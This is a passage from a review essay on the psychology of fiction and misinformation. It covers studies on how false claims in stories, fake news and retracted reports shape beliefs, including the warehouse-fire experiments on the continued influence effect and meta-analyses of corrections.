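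Their first study included 78 Belgians recruited through Facebook. Thirty-seven watched the episode and then rated three conspiracy beliefs related to it, for example that some groups have extremely advanced, secret military technology. The other 41 rated the beliefs before watching. Those who had seen the episode averaged 4.35 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.83 for those who had not. The episode seemed, if anything, to have made people more doubtful, but the difference was not significant (p = .086). The two groups also scored about the same on a general measure of conspiracy thinking (p = .47).

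Nera and colleagues then registered a prediction that they would find the same reversal in a larger sample. They recruited 216 people in the United Kingdom and kept the 166 who passed their checks. These participants read a summary of the episode and watched only its last eight minutes. The groups hardly differed (F = 0.07, p = .79).

Nera and colleagues combined the two studies and calculated that the data were about 4.5 times as likely if the episode had no effect as if it had an effect in either direction. The data were 20 times as likely if the episode had no effect as if it increased conspiracy beliefs. This is good evidence against an increase of the size that psychologists usually look for, but it can't rule out a very small one.

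The episode may have been unconvincing. British viewers rated the idea that the US government was concealing alien contact 3.3 out of 7 for being based on fact, compared with 4.6 for the idea that it assassinates people who know state secrets. Nera and colleagues contrast the episode with Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which did change viewers' beliefs about the Kennedy assassination in an earlier study. Stone had presented his film as the product of rigorous journalistic inquiry, and it contained nothing supernatural. The contrast fits the view that the barrier mostly holds, since the film that influenced viewers was one its director had vouched for. However, the film and the episode differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much his endorsement mattered.

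In both studies, people more inclined toward conspiracy theories enjoyed the episode more. In the British sample, this seemed to be because they found it more plausible and coherent. Fans of conspiracy fiction could therefore believe in more conspiracies than other people do even if fiction never changed anyone's mind.

### Fake news and behavior

Even when people absorb a false claim, it may have little effect on what they do. Greene, Brassil and colleagues (2025) ran three studies of this in *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure*. In the first, they used a made-up news story about food contamination with 2,397 participants and later invited 143 of them to taste the food in a laboratory. The story had no significant effect on attitudes toward the food or on how much of it people ate. A second study, with 417 people, confirmed that the result was not specific to that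 story.

The third study, with 413 people, used misinformation that cast doubt on climate change. People who read it were less likely to sign an online petition, but it did not affect two other measured behaviors.

The tasting test was fairly small. Even if it had compared just two equal-sized groups, it would probably have detected only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Smaller effects are plausible. *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior*, an earlier experiment on COVID-19 misinformation, found that people who read a false story about a forthcoming contact-tracing app reported being 5% less willing to download it.

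People also usually encounter misinformation more than once. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a study of 166 countries between 2000 and 2018 in which a one-point rise on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation on social media was associated with a two-percentage-point drop in average vaccination rates from year to year. This correlation is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. The statement also reports that misinformation worsened beliefs, attitudes or intentions in 49% of the studies in one review, few of which measured real behavior.

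Fake news is only an indirect comparison with fiction, because its writers want readers to believe it. It isn't marked as invented, so it doesn't test whether people can keep marked content out of their beliefs. Even if open fiction is less credible than fake news, it could affect behavior more, because a novel holds people's attention for hours and they may read it less critically. Greene's results are better evidence that a single false message rarely changes behavior than that the barrier around fiction is strong.

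### Whether a test answer is a belief

The sceptic can also question the standard measure of leakage. A student who writes "Atlantic" may not believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. She may be guessing or writing the first name that comes to mind. She might also assume that an experimenter who hands her a story and then a quiz wants her to use the story. People normally rely on their beliefs when they reason and act, but a quiz requires only an answer, and a wrong answer has no consequences.

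Guessing alone can't explain the results. Readers repeated errors from the stories even when told to leave a question blank if they didn't know, and even on questions they had answered correctly two weeks earlier. Mikell and Powell's participants even seem to have reasoned from the false statements they read, but those statements came from lists of trivia, so a similar test with stories would be stronger evidence against the guessing explanation.

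Another way to separate beliefs from guesses is to ask people how sure they are. In one set of experiments, psychologists gave 28 students a version of the kidnapping story from Appel and Richter's experiment, again with eight true and eight false claims. For example, a character might say that frequent tooth brushing leads to gum disease. Earlier testing had shown that more than 90% of similar students knew the truth about these topics. The students then judged statements true or false and rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (sure). Another 28 students did the same after reading an unrelated mystery.

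| What students had read | Errors | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in the story | 24% | 4.14 | 3.72 |
| True claims in the story | 11% | 4.48 | 3.44 |
| The unrelated mystery | 12% | 4.40 | 3.57 |

False claims doubled the error rate, from 12% to 24%. Students were on average much surer of their wrong answers than they would have been of random guesses. Familiar wording doesn't explain the errors either, because half the test statements reversed what the story had claimed, and false claims produced errors on those as well as on the rest. For example, a student who had read that brushing causes gum disease might have to judge the statement that brushing prevents it.

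The confidence ratings also give the sceptic some support. Even after reading false claims, students were less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so some errors were probably tentative. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, similarly found that 503 people judging news headlines were more likely to be right when they were confident in a particular judgment. However, people with more general confidence in their abilities were less accurate.

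If the errors were only tentative, students should have avoided them when allowed to say "unsure". In a second experiment, another 28 students had that option but used it for only 7% of statements. They still made errors 19% of the time after false claims and 4% after true ones. In a third experiment, with 71 students, strongly urging students to answer only when very certain lowered errors from 16% to 10%, but also lowered correct answers from 84% to 74%. The instructions did not significantly change the effect of the false claims. Students had some doubts about their wrong answers but could not use those doubts to identify which answers were wrong.

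The students also became less sure of their correct answers after reading false claims. Rapp and Withall (2023) describe this as a more general pattern in which inaccurate information leaves people confused about what is true and doubtful of what they know. A student who was certain that brushing prevents gum disease and is now only fairly sure has changed her belief a little, even if she still answers correctly. Error counts, the usual measure, miss this change, so they may overstate how many readers firmly believe a story's false claims and understate how many have been influenced by them.

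### What the sceptic still has to explain

The tooth-brushing result is hard for the sceptic to explain. The claim that brushing leads to gum disease is not an obscure detail that an author might easily get wrong. Readers met it as a character's opinion, with no sign that the author shared it, and most of them already knew better. About three-quarters of answers after false claims were still correct, but we can't credit the barrier around fiction for all of these, because students who know that brushing is good for their gums might have resisted the claim just as well in a magazine article.

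Stories can also change opinions on controversial subjects, at least briefly. Nera and colleagues describe an experiment in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for gay marriage. *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact* argues that readers may draw evidence from what happens in literature and apply it to their own lives.

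*Fictional narratives change beliefs* reports three exact replications of the experiment in which students resisted a story's weak claims only when the story was set at their own school. The replications gave only mixed support to the original findings. If a familiar setting doesn't reliably make readers more critical, one of the better pieces of evidence that readers can keep false claims out is weaker.

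People absorb false claims from stories even after being warned that the stories may contain errors. This is another problem for the sceptic's view that readers accept false details because they assume the author is reliable. If that were the reason, a warning should remove most of the effect. A sceptic might answer that a general warning doesn't tell readers which sentences to distrust. That would explain why a reader still believes the sentence about the Atlantic, but not why she becomes less sure that brushing her teeth is good for her gums.

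## What makes more or less of a story leak

The five explanations disagree about what should reduce leakage. If the barrier between fiction and belief mostly holds, telling readers that a story is invented should reduce leakage a lot. If readers accept claims first and need effort to reject them, an easier text or more time should help. But if they answer a quiz with whatever comes to mind most easily, spending more time on a false sentence could increase leakage. Experimenters have varied all of these conditions.

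### Labeling a story as fact or fiction

In 1999, Strange and Leung gave readers the same narrative labeled as either news or fiction. It was equally persuasive under both labels, according to *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*. Melanie Green and her co-workers also found equal persuasion in 2006, although readers scrutinized the text more closely when they thought it was factual. Labels may therefore affect readers even when persuasion is equal, because readers may trust news more than fiction but also check it more, and these tendencies could cancel out.

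*When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of labeling a story as fact or fiction on a much larger and more varied group than the usual few dozen students. About 2,100 people took part online, and the final analysis included 1,742, from teenagers to people in their nineties. Each read one of four Dutch short stories. Some were told beforehand that the writer was a columnist who drew on real events, and others that he wrote fiction from his imagination. The label had no significant effect on how long people spent reading, how absorbed they felt or how well they later recognized pictures of the story's events, and it made almost no difference to how much they liked the story.

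Hartung and colleagues' experiment suggests that people don't read more defensively just because they know a story is invented. This is only indirect evidence about leakage, because the researchers did not plant false facts in the stories or ask what readers believed afterward. The result is also less certain than the sample size suggests. The estimated effect of the label on transportation was 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.23, so the data don't rule out a difference of about half a point. Hartung and colleagues also acknowledge that the label may have been too subtle.

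In earlier studies, people who were told that a text came from a newspaper read it faster and remembered its events better, while those who were told it came from a novel remembered its exact wording better. Hartung and colleagues think this happened because people have different goals when they read newspapers and novels. If so, the label "newspaper" changes readers' goals as well as marking the text as factual, so comparisons that use it don't isolate the effect of fictionality.

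*Amazing but true*, a study of truth labels and enjoyment, suggested, however, that readers rely more on factual stories than on fictional ones to update their ideas about reality. Labels may therefore matter for some kinds of story or belief. But they haven't had the large and consistent effect we would expect if the barrier were the main thing keeping false claims out. These mixed results also count against the idea that readers adjust their trust to the accuracy of the source. They don't help much in choosing among the other three explanations, which all allow readers to be affected by a story they know is fiction.

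### Warnings, easier texts and slower reading

Readers learn from a fiction label only that the author made up the story. A warning about factual errors gives them a more specific reason to doubt it. In the first experiment of *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but the warning did not reduce how much the students relied on the stories. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, note that such warnings failed whether they came before or after reading.

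The later warning, given just before the quiz, should have worked if readers repeat errors only because they don't think about the story when they see a question. It failed, perhaps because it can't help readers who believe they knew the answer all along, as many of Marsh's earlier participants did. Remembering the source well may not prevent the errors either. *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories* (Fazio and Marsh, 2008) found that the older children remembered sources better but were the only ones to repeat the errors.

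Another possibility is that warned readers want to check the facts, but following the plot takes all their attention. Marsh and Fazio's second experiment tested this by warning all the students and using stories written at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level. The easier version should have left college students plenty of attention for spotting mistakes, but they repeated no fewer errors after reading it.

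When Fazio and Marsh then presented the stories more slowly, readers repeated more errors. In some other tasks, such as remembering which words were on a list, extra time reduces false memories because people can examine each item more carefully. The story result counts against the view that readers accept claims first and reject them if they have time. It fits the idea that the extra time mainly helped readers learn the false sentences.

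These readers may not have known which sentences to distrust. In *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) used font color to mark the phrases that needed checking, so readers only had to decide whether each was right. The stories contained correct and misleading information about both familiar and obscure facts. Readers repeated the errors more often when the phrases were marked.

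Color draws attention to a phrase, and people remember what they attend to. Students are also used to textbooks that highlight what they are supposed to learn, so some may have taken the color as a recommendation. In either case, the false claim was highlighted, and many readers knew enough to reject it. They seem to have had the opportunity to judge it but not the inclination. This is a problem for explanations based on limited attention, though people may still accept claims by default and seldom review them.

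### Knowing the right answer

In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, knowing the right answer did not protect Fazio's participants from the stories' errors, however confident they had been in that answer. According to an article in The Conversation that describes the experiment, they were warned two weeks after the first quiz that the stories might contain false information, and then read, for example, a character's passing remark that the Indian Ocean was the largest in the world.

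Other studies have found fewer story errors for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Both results can be right, because raw counts of story errors include wrong answers that people would have given anyway. Suppose that a reader writes the name from the story on 30% of questions because it comes to mind first, and answers the rest as if she had never read the story. Suppose also that without the story, 10% of people would give that wrong answer about an obscure fact, but only 2% would about a famous one. The expected results are as follows.

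| | Story errors without the claim | Story errors after the false claim | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | 10% | 37% | 27 points |
| Famous fact | 2% | 31% | 29 points |

The numbers are invented, but they show how people can make fewer story errors about famous facts even when the story affects those facts just as much. Sorting facts by published norms also means comparing different facts, and it may be harder to invent a believable wrong answer to a question that nearly everyone can answer. Fazio's team instead sorted the questions by what each participant had shown they knew, so the same fact could count as known for one person and unknown for another.

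Independent evidence also supports the assumption that readers sometimes write the first name that comes to mind without consulting what they know. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Brashier, Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false statement made it seem truer even to people who knew better. Their statistical model, which estimates how often people use different ways of reaching an answer, indicated that people sometimes judge a statement by how easily they process it, even when they have the relevant knowledge. They call this "knowledge neglect".

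Stories affect how readers judge even claims that almost everyone can judge correctly, as the experiments on confidence showed with claims about tooth brushing. Rapp and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in 28 other students who read the kidnapping story. These students misjudged 29.4% of statements about topics the characters had got wrong and 14.5% about topics they had got right. Students who had read an unrelated mystery also misjudged 14.5%.

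In this experiment, the true claims didn't measurably help readers, since most already believed them, but the false claims doubled their errors. The gap of about 15 points is smaller than the 32-point leakage rate in the first experiment on narrators, which used trivia such as the size of oceans. This may be another case of false claims leaking less when they contradict well-known facts. But the students in the narrator experiment had to produce answers, whereas Rapp's students judged complete statements, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

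Knowledge can also fail to protect people from a story that contains no false statements. The Conversation describes a 1989 study in which Richard Gerrig gave people short, factual accounts of events such as the election of George Washington. People took longer to confirm that Washington had become president if their account emphasized facts that made his election look doubtful. They still knew the answer, so the delay is evidence of hesitation rather than a changed belief.

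A story can override what people know only up to a point. A reader might accept St. Petersburg as the capital of Russia, but according to the same article, Rapp found that it is much harder to persuade anyone that the capital is Brasilia. People may notice flagrant errors and reject them, or "Brasilia" may not come to mind when someone later asks about Russia. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could ask readers to mark errors as they read. If they marked St. Petersburg as often as Brasilia but later repeated St. Petersburg more often, the difference would have to arise when they remembered the story.

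### Fantasy worlds and familiar places

Rapp, Scott Hinze and two colleagues put true and false information about the real world into stories with unrealistic settings, such as fantasy and science fiction. *Credible narrators and misinformed readers* reports that people used the false information less than when it came from realistic stories. The Conversation contrasts *The Hobbit* with Philippa Gregory's *The Other Boleyn Girl*, a historical novel that contains many inaccuracies. On this evidence, Gregory's readers are more likely than Tolkien's to learn false facts.

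Readers pick up fewer false facts from stories with unrealistic settings, which is the best evidence from these experiments that they can keep a story apart from what they believe. We would also expect this result if people trusted stories in proportion to how much they could learn from them, since an author who invents dragons has less reason to get geography right. Rapp and his co-workers suggested that an unrealistic setting leads readers to evaluate information more and keep better track of its source. The result also fits the memory view, because a fact is easier to trace if the scene around it was strange.

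It would help to know whether fantasy also reduces what people learn from true statements. If readers keep everything in the story separate from their beliefs about the real world, they should learn less from both true and false statements. If they judge each claim individually, they should pick up fewer errors but still learn the true facts, as students did from the careless narrators.

A fantasy setting reduces how many false claims readers absorb from a story, while a fiction label does not, even though both show that the story is invented. One difference is that readers see a label only once, before they begin, while a story about wizards reminds them throughout. Another is that a label gives readers little reason to doubt a realistic novel's facts, since the novel can be entirely invented and still be reliable about oceans. In the framework of Gander and colleagues, readers who meet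 a claim in an impossible world may link the claim itself to fiction, which they would not do in a novel about a sailor.

The evidence that a familiar setting makes readers resist a story's claims is much weaker. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis found that students resisted the claims only when the story was set at their own school. In three replications by Wheeler, Green and Brock, reported in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, students consistently became more willing to accept the characters' statements, but setting the story at their own school did not make them more resistant.

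Wheeler and colleagues looked for an explanation in how closely readers scrutinized the stories and in their "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard. Without further evidence, the simplest conclusion is that the original difference arose by chance or depended on something peculiar to the first group of students. When Rapp and colleagues later used a version of the same story with students at Northwestern University, they moved it from Yale to Carleton College as a precaution, to make the setting less familiar.

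### Stories and lists

In both experiments in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, people learned more errors from lists than from the more engaging stories. One reason may be that readers following a plot concentrate on how events connect and neglect incidental details. Fazio and her co-authors tested this by having people fill in letters missing from words, which forces them to attend to individual words instead of the plot. People who did this while reading the story later repeated more of its errors. The task made no difference with the list, presumably because people reading a list already attend to each sentence separately. This too suggests that people repeat the details they have stored best.

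Rapp and colleagues also measured how transported readers were by the kidnapping story. These scores were unrelated to how many false claims the students accepted. With 28 readers of that story, the sample may have been too small to detect a modest relationship, but the result doesn't support the idea that the most absorbed readers pick up the most errors.

Readers learned more errors when they had to fill in letters, whereas searching for hard words had earlier weakened the effect of Green and Brock's story about the boy and his dog. Both tasks drew attention from the plot to the words. Absorption may therefore help readers draw lessons from a plot but make them less likely to learn its incidental facts. However, the two experiments used different stories and tasks, and Green and Brock's result was fragile.

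### Checking each claim

In the third experiment of their 2006 study, Marsh and Fazio had students press a key each time they detected an error in the story. This reduced the number of errors the students later repeated but did not eliminate them. The same kind of instruction also reduced errors in the research on slower reading. Marsh and Fazio concluded that people do not monitor fiction for truth on their own but can do so if they are reminded at every step.

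Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, reports that students later repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed while reading. That is close to the 4.6% of story errors that students in the first narrator experiment made after reading the neutral version. But people who have just spotted a mistake presumably know the right answer and would seldom make that mistake otherwise, so some of the 5% probably leaked from the story. The amount is still small compared with what leaked when readers weren't checking for errors.

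In a more demanding version, Rapp and colleagues gave 28 students a pencil and asked them to correct anything in the kidnapping story that they thought was inaccurate. The students corrected about half of the false claims. Afterward, they misjudged 18.5% of statements on topics where the story had been wrong and 14.1% where it had been right. This gap of 4.4 points was smaller than the 14.9-point gap for students who had only read the story. If the instruction to correct the text is treated as a label, the label discount is about 0.7. However, the two gaps come from separate experiments, and the difference between them was not significant when the researchers treated the students as a random sample.

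They therefore ran a third experiment in which they randomly assigned 96 students to read the story, correct it, or highlight its errors without correcting them. They also removed the arguments the characters had given for their claims, such as that a seat belt could trap someone in a burning car. The table shows how many statements each group misjudged.

| What students did | After true claims | After false claims | Difference |
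|---|---|---|---|
| Only read | 9.4% | 19.5% | 10.2 points |
| Highlighted errors | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 points |
| Corrected errors | 10.2% | 8.6% | −1.6 points |

Students who only read the story still made twice as many mistakes after false claims, even though these were now bare assertions. For students who highlighted or corrected errors, the story had no detectable effect. That would be a label discount of about 1, but with only 32 students in each group, a few points of leakage could easily have gone unnoticed. The effect of the false claims differed significantly between the groups (p = .03).

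How readers used their time seems to have mattered more than how much they spent. The students who made corrections spent about 24 minutes on the story, compared with just under 20 for those who only read it, but the benefit of correcting remained when Rapp and colleagues controlled for reading time. In Fazio and Marsh's research, slower reading alone had led readers to learn more false facts.

The benefit was mostly limited to the errors that students marked. Those who made corrections misjudged 4% of statements related to false claims they had marked and 27% of those related to claims they had missed. This gap overstates the effect of marking, because students could mark only the claims they recognized as false, which they would probably have judged correctly anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and is the better evidence that checking helps. Still,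 the high error rate for missed claims suggests that a generally critical attitude helped readers little unless they applied it to the particular claim.

Highlighting helped Rapp's readers but harmed Eslick's, although both groups ended up with colored phrases on the page. Rapp's students had to choose the phrases themselves. They did this by comparing the claims with what they knew, so they may have stored the correction along with the mistake. Retrieving the right answer once may also have made it easier to retrieve later.

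The second possibility could explain why answering the questions correctly beforehand did not protect people. Fazio's participants retrieved the right answers two weeks before they read the errors, and in another study by Rapp, retrieving the right information just before reading didn't help either. In both cases the false claim came last. A reader who corrects a sentence retrieves the truth after seeing the error, so the truth is more recent. If this is why checking works, it should also work when readers correct the story at the end of each page.

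The benefits of checking also partly support Gilbert's view that disbelief takes effort. Readers can reject false claims as they read, and doing so protects them, much as judging statements about glarks helped Gilbert's students. His view is wrong mainly in suggesting that readers fail to do this because they lack time or attention. Similarly, Sparks and Rapp found that people considered an informant's honesty when forming impressions of a character only if they were told both to pay attention to the informant's credibility and to evaluate the character explicitly.

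Salovich and Rapp reported in 2020 that people were less likely to be influenced by errors in stories if they were told beforehand to reflect on how susceptible they were to inaccurate information in general. Readers could do this once before starting a novel, whereas correcting every page would spoil it for most people. The result is surprising because ordinary warnings had failed. An ordinary warning is about the text, and readers who are confident in their own judgment may assume that they will notice any mistakes. Reflecting on their own susceptibility might undermine that confidence. The result seems to conflict with Rapp's earlier finding that readers benefited only on the claims they marked, unless reflection led them to check more claims silently.

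None of this research shows how much checking a story would hinder readers who want to learn from it. In Rapp's experiments, students who checked the story did about as well after reading true claims as those who did not, but nearly all of them already knew those facts. Someone who knew nothing about whaling could not check a chapter of *Moby Dick* this way.

The last column of the table uses short names for the five views: "acceptance" (people accept claims before judging them), "memory" (people lose or ignore the source of a claim), "imagining" (imagining is a kind of experience), "learning" (leakage is a side effect of learning), and "barrier" (a barrier mostly keeps fiction from leaking into belief).

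| Moderator | Size of effect | Strength of evidence | View it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction label | Little or none | Moderate, with some contrary results | Acceptance, memory or imagining |
| General warning | No reduction | Fairly strong for factual errors | Memory, or acceptance if readers rarely check |
| Easier text | No reduction | Limited to one experiment | Memory |
| Slower presentation | More errors | Limited | Memory |
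| Highlighting by the experimenter | More errors | Limited | Memory |
| Knowing the right answer | No protection in the most direct test | Strong for plausible errors, weak for flagrant ones | Memory |
| Fantasy setting | Fewer errors | Moderate | Barrier or learning |
| Familiar setting | Uncertain | Weak, since three replications failed to find it | None |
| List instead of story | More errors from lists | Moderate, from two experiments | Memory, against transportation |
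| Checking each claim | Label discount of about 0.7 to 1 | Fairly strong that it helps, weak on how much | Acceptance or memory |
| Reflecting on one's own susceptibility | Fewer errors | Limited | Acceptance |

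## Whether a false claim can be taken back

Readers who marked a story's errors as they read mostly avoided repeating them. But people often learn that a claim was false only later, from someone else, as when a newspaper prints a correction. Many people who understand a retraction and can repeat it still reason as if the original claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

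### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment uses a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised it in 1988. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert developed it further in two conference papers and then in a 1994 article that named the effect.

*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) describes an experiment in which 64 students read a booklet of 13 messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page. The fifth message said that a closet in the warehouse contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Seven messages later, some students read that the closet had been empty before the fire. A control group read from the start that it was empty.

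The students then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions covered facts in the reports. Ten more required inferences about, for example, what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Carelessly stored paint and gas would be a good answer to either question. Finally, the students said whether they had noticed any corrections.

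Every student who read the late retraction remembered it. Even so, they made an average of 2.7 references to the paint or gas as if it had been there, compared with 1.0 in the control group.

In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert tested whether people give up a false explanation more readily when they get an alternative. Some of their 81 students read only that the closet had been empty. Others also read that gasoline-soaked rags had been found in suspicious circumstances, which pointed to arson.

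| What students read | Inferences that fit paint and gas | Direct references to paint or gas | Remembered the retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, never retracted | 4.32 | 3.47 | – |
| Claim, then retraction | 4.14 | 3.71 | 95.2% |
| Claim, then retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 | 75.0% |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 | – |

The retraction alone had almost no effect. With the last group as the baseline, its label discount for inferences is about 0.08, compared with 0.77 for the retraction with signs of arson. The baseline is imperfect because students in the first two groups read nothing about arson. The scoring was also generous, counting any mention of carelessness and any mention of the closet that didn't note it was empty. This helps explain why students who had never heard of the paint still scored 2.10.

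Psychologists often cite this result to show that a correction should supply an alternative explanation. But the alternative barely reduced direct references to the paint and gas (a discount of only about 0.07). Students who suspected arson stopped using the paint to explain most of what happened but still mentioned it.

People can mention the paint without believing that it caused the fire. In another experiment in the same paper, 64.5% of 61 students referred to the paint or gas as if it had been there, but only 13.1% named it when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Counts of references therefore probably overstate how many people believed the claim, though these figures include students who never read a retraction.

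### Why people go on using a retracted claim

One explanation is that readers discard the false claim but overlook the conclusions they already drew from it, such as that the gas cylinders caused the explosions. To test this, Johnson and Seifert had some students in the 1992 experiment read the retraction immediately after the claim, before they read about the features of the fire that the paint and gas might explain. These students had few conclusions to revise, but they referred to the paint or gas 3.5 times, no less often than those who read the retraction late. They must have drawn at least some of their conclusions after learning that the closet was empty.

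A newer version of this explanation is that readers fail to connect the retraction with the claim and to work out what it changes. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*. Participants read that an Estonian company had lost money after letting employees choose their own hours, then read a correction that blamed expired contracts. In two studies, people who were better at logical reasoning changed their attitudes more after the correction, but enjoying hard thinking made no significant difference.

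Johnson and Seifert proposed that a retraction leaves a gap in the reader's understanding of what caused what. Without the gas cylinders, nothing explains the explosions, and she may prefer a complete but false account to a true but incomplete one. The experiment with 61 students supports this. Students who read that the paint and gas cylinders were in the closet made an average of 3.88 inferences about such materials without a retraction and 3.40 with one. Others read that a store across the street sold these materials, which could not easily have caused the fire from there. They made an average of 1.13 such inferences, although 80% could say what the store sold, so remembering the materials was not enough to make students use them in their inferences.

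A later experiment complicates this conclusion. As Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe it, Saoirse Connor Desai and Stian Reimers gave a control group only the retraction, which stated that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. This group referred to the materials as often as people who had read both the original claim and the retraction. Perhaps readers who lack an explanation for the fire can get one from the denial itself. Or the retraction may have worked, and both groups mentioned paint and gas only as often as anyone would when explaining a fire. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because every group read about the materials.

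A third explanation is that students fail to retrieve the retraction, which closely resembles the view that readers remember a fact but don't use what they know about its source. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering that there were none takes a deliberate search. Students could still report the retraction when asked about corrections, because that question prompted the search. Failed retrieval also explains why an alternative cause helps, since "arson" is another answer that comes to mind easily. And it explains better than the causal gap does why students kept mentioning the paint when they no longer needed it.

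If people relied on retracted claims only because they forgot the retraction, the effect should be absent at first and grow over time. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, tested 770 people on similar reports after one minute or two days. Corrections became somewhat less effective over the two days. But after one minute, people who had read a corrected claim already relied on it slightly more than people who had never read it, and the effect size was similar after two days. So the effect starts before people have had time to forget much. Hutmacher and colleagues also cite recordings of brain activity suggesting that weak integration of the correction and strong memory for the false claim both contribute.

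These explanations all treat continued reliance as a mistake. *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) cites an argument by Connor Desai and colleagues that it can be rational if the original claim came from a more reliable source than the retraction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a warehouse closet contains gas cylinders. She then reads a report of cylinders there, which is four times as likely if they are there as if they aren't. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. An equally reliable retraction would bring her back to 20%. But if the retraction is only twice as likely when there are no cylinders as when there are, the odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%, so she should still think cylinders more likely than she did before reading the report.

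Some evidence suggests that people reason in roughly this way. Buczel and colleagues describe research in which a retraction worked only if it came from a trustworthy source, while the source's expertise made no difference. People also tend to believe misinformation more than its retraction. In their own experiment, however, the source's reliability had no effect on people who had received no special preparation. How strongly people believed the misinformation predicted how much they relied on it, but how strongly they believed the retraction did not.

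Distrust seems unlikely to explain the whole effect in the warehouse experiments, where the retraction came from a police investigator and clearly identified the error. Researchers could test this better by asking each reader how likely it is that the investigator was right. A reader who relied on the claim about the gas cylinders more than her answer justified would be making a mistake by her own standards.

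### How large the effect is, and whether corrections backfire

Laurent and colleagues repeated the warehouse experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four answers, one of which involved the paint and gas. Those who had read the claim and its retraction gave that answer 21.7 points across the six questions, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read the claim. An even split would give it 15. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.29), less than half the 1.52 found in the original experiment.

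The average effect across many experiments is smaller still. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation in the face of correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was a correlation of only .05 (p = .045), or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect may also depend on the subject. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed evidence that retracted claims continue to influence people's impressions of others.

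*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) pooled 65 results on how much corrections reduce belief in misinformation, which is a separate question from how much remains afterward. The average effect was moderate (r = .35). Corrections worked much better on misinformation that researchers had made up (r = .48) than on real-world misinformation (r = .14). People have usually encountered real misinformation before and may care whether it is true, so the warehouse experiments could overstate how well corrections work outside the laboratory.

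Confusing the two quantities led to a dispute over a 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín. They reported that attempts to correct science misinformation were on average unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this figure pooled two distinct effects.

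Suppose misinformation raises someone's belief in a false claim from 2 to 6 on a ten-point scale, and a correction lowers it to 4. Chan and Albarracín counted the part of the increase that a correction removed as positive and the part that remained as negative. This correction would therefore score zero, two minus two, even though it reversed half the increase.

In their 2025 reply, Chan and Albarracín defended the combined measure, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They also said they had never suggested that corrections had no effect, and estimated the average effect of a correction by itself at 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50), which is the figure most readers would have wanted. It is still only a rough guide because, as the blog Data Colada points out, the studies differ so much that even the separate averages mean little.

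The dispute also affects claims that corrections backfire. Backfiring usually means that people believe the false claim more after reading the correction than before. Chan and Albarracín instead used the term for a negative score on their combined measure. By that standard, a correction that lowered a person's belief from 6 to 5 would have backfired, because the belief that remained (5) was greater than the amount removed (1).

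Backfiring in the usual sense seems to be rare at most. Buczel and colleagues mention a report of it but also cite research that questions it. In the pooled results, corrections usually reduce belief in the false claim. The average could hide a minority who believe the claim more after a correction, for instance because it threatens their political identity. That possibility is a reason to look for such people, but not a reason to stop issuing corrections.

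### What helps

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, warned people before they read the reports. Explaining the continued influence effect in detail reduced their reliance on the retracted claim more than a general reminder that the media don't always check facts did. Similarly, general warnings about errors in stories did little, but asking readers to reflect on their own susceptibility helped.

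Buczel and colleagues conclude from earlier work that combining a specific warning with an alternative explanation helps more than either alone. Outside the laboratory, though, nobody can warn people about a particular falsehood before it appears, and investigators often don't know the real cause to offer instead. Repeating a retraction helps only if people have encountered the misinformation several times.

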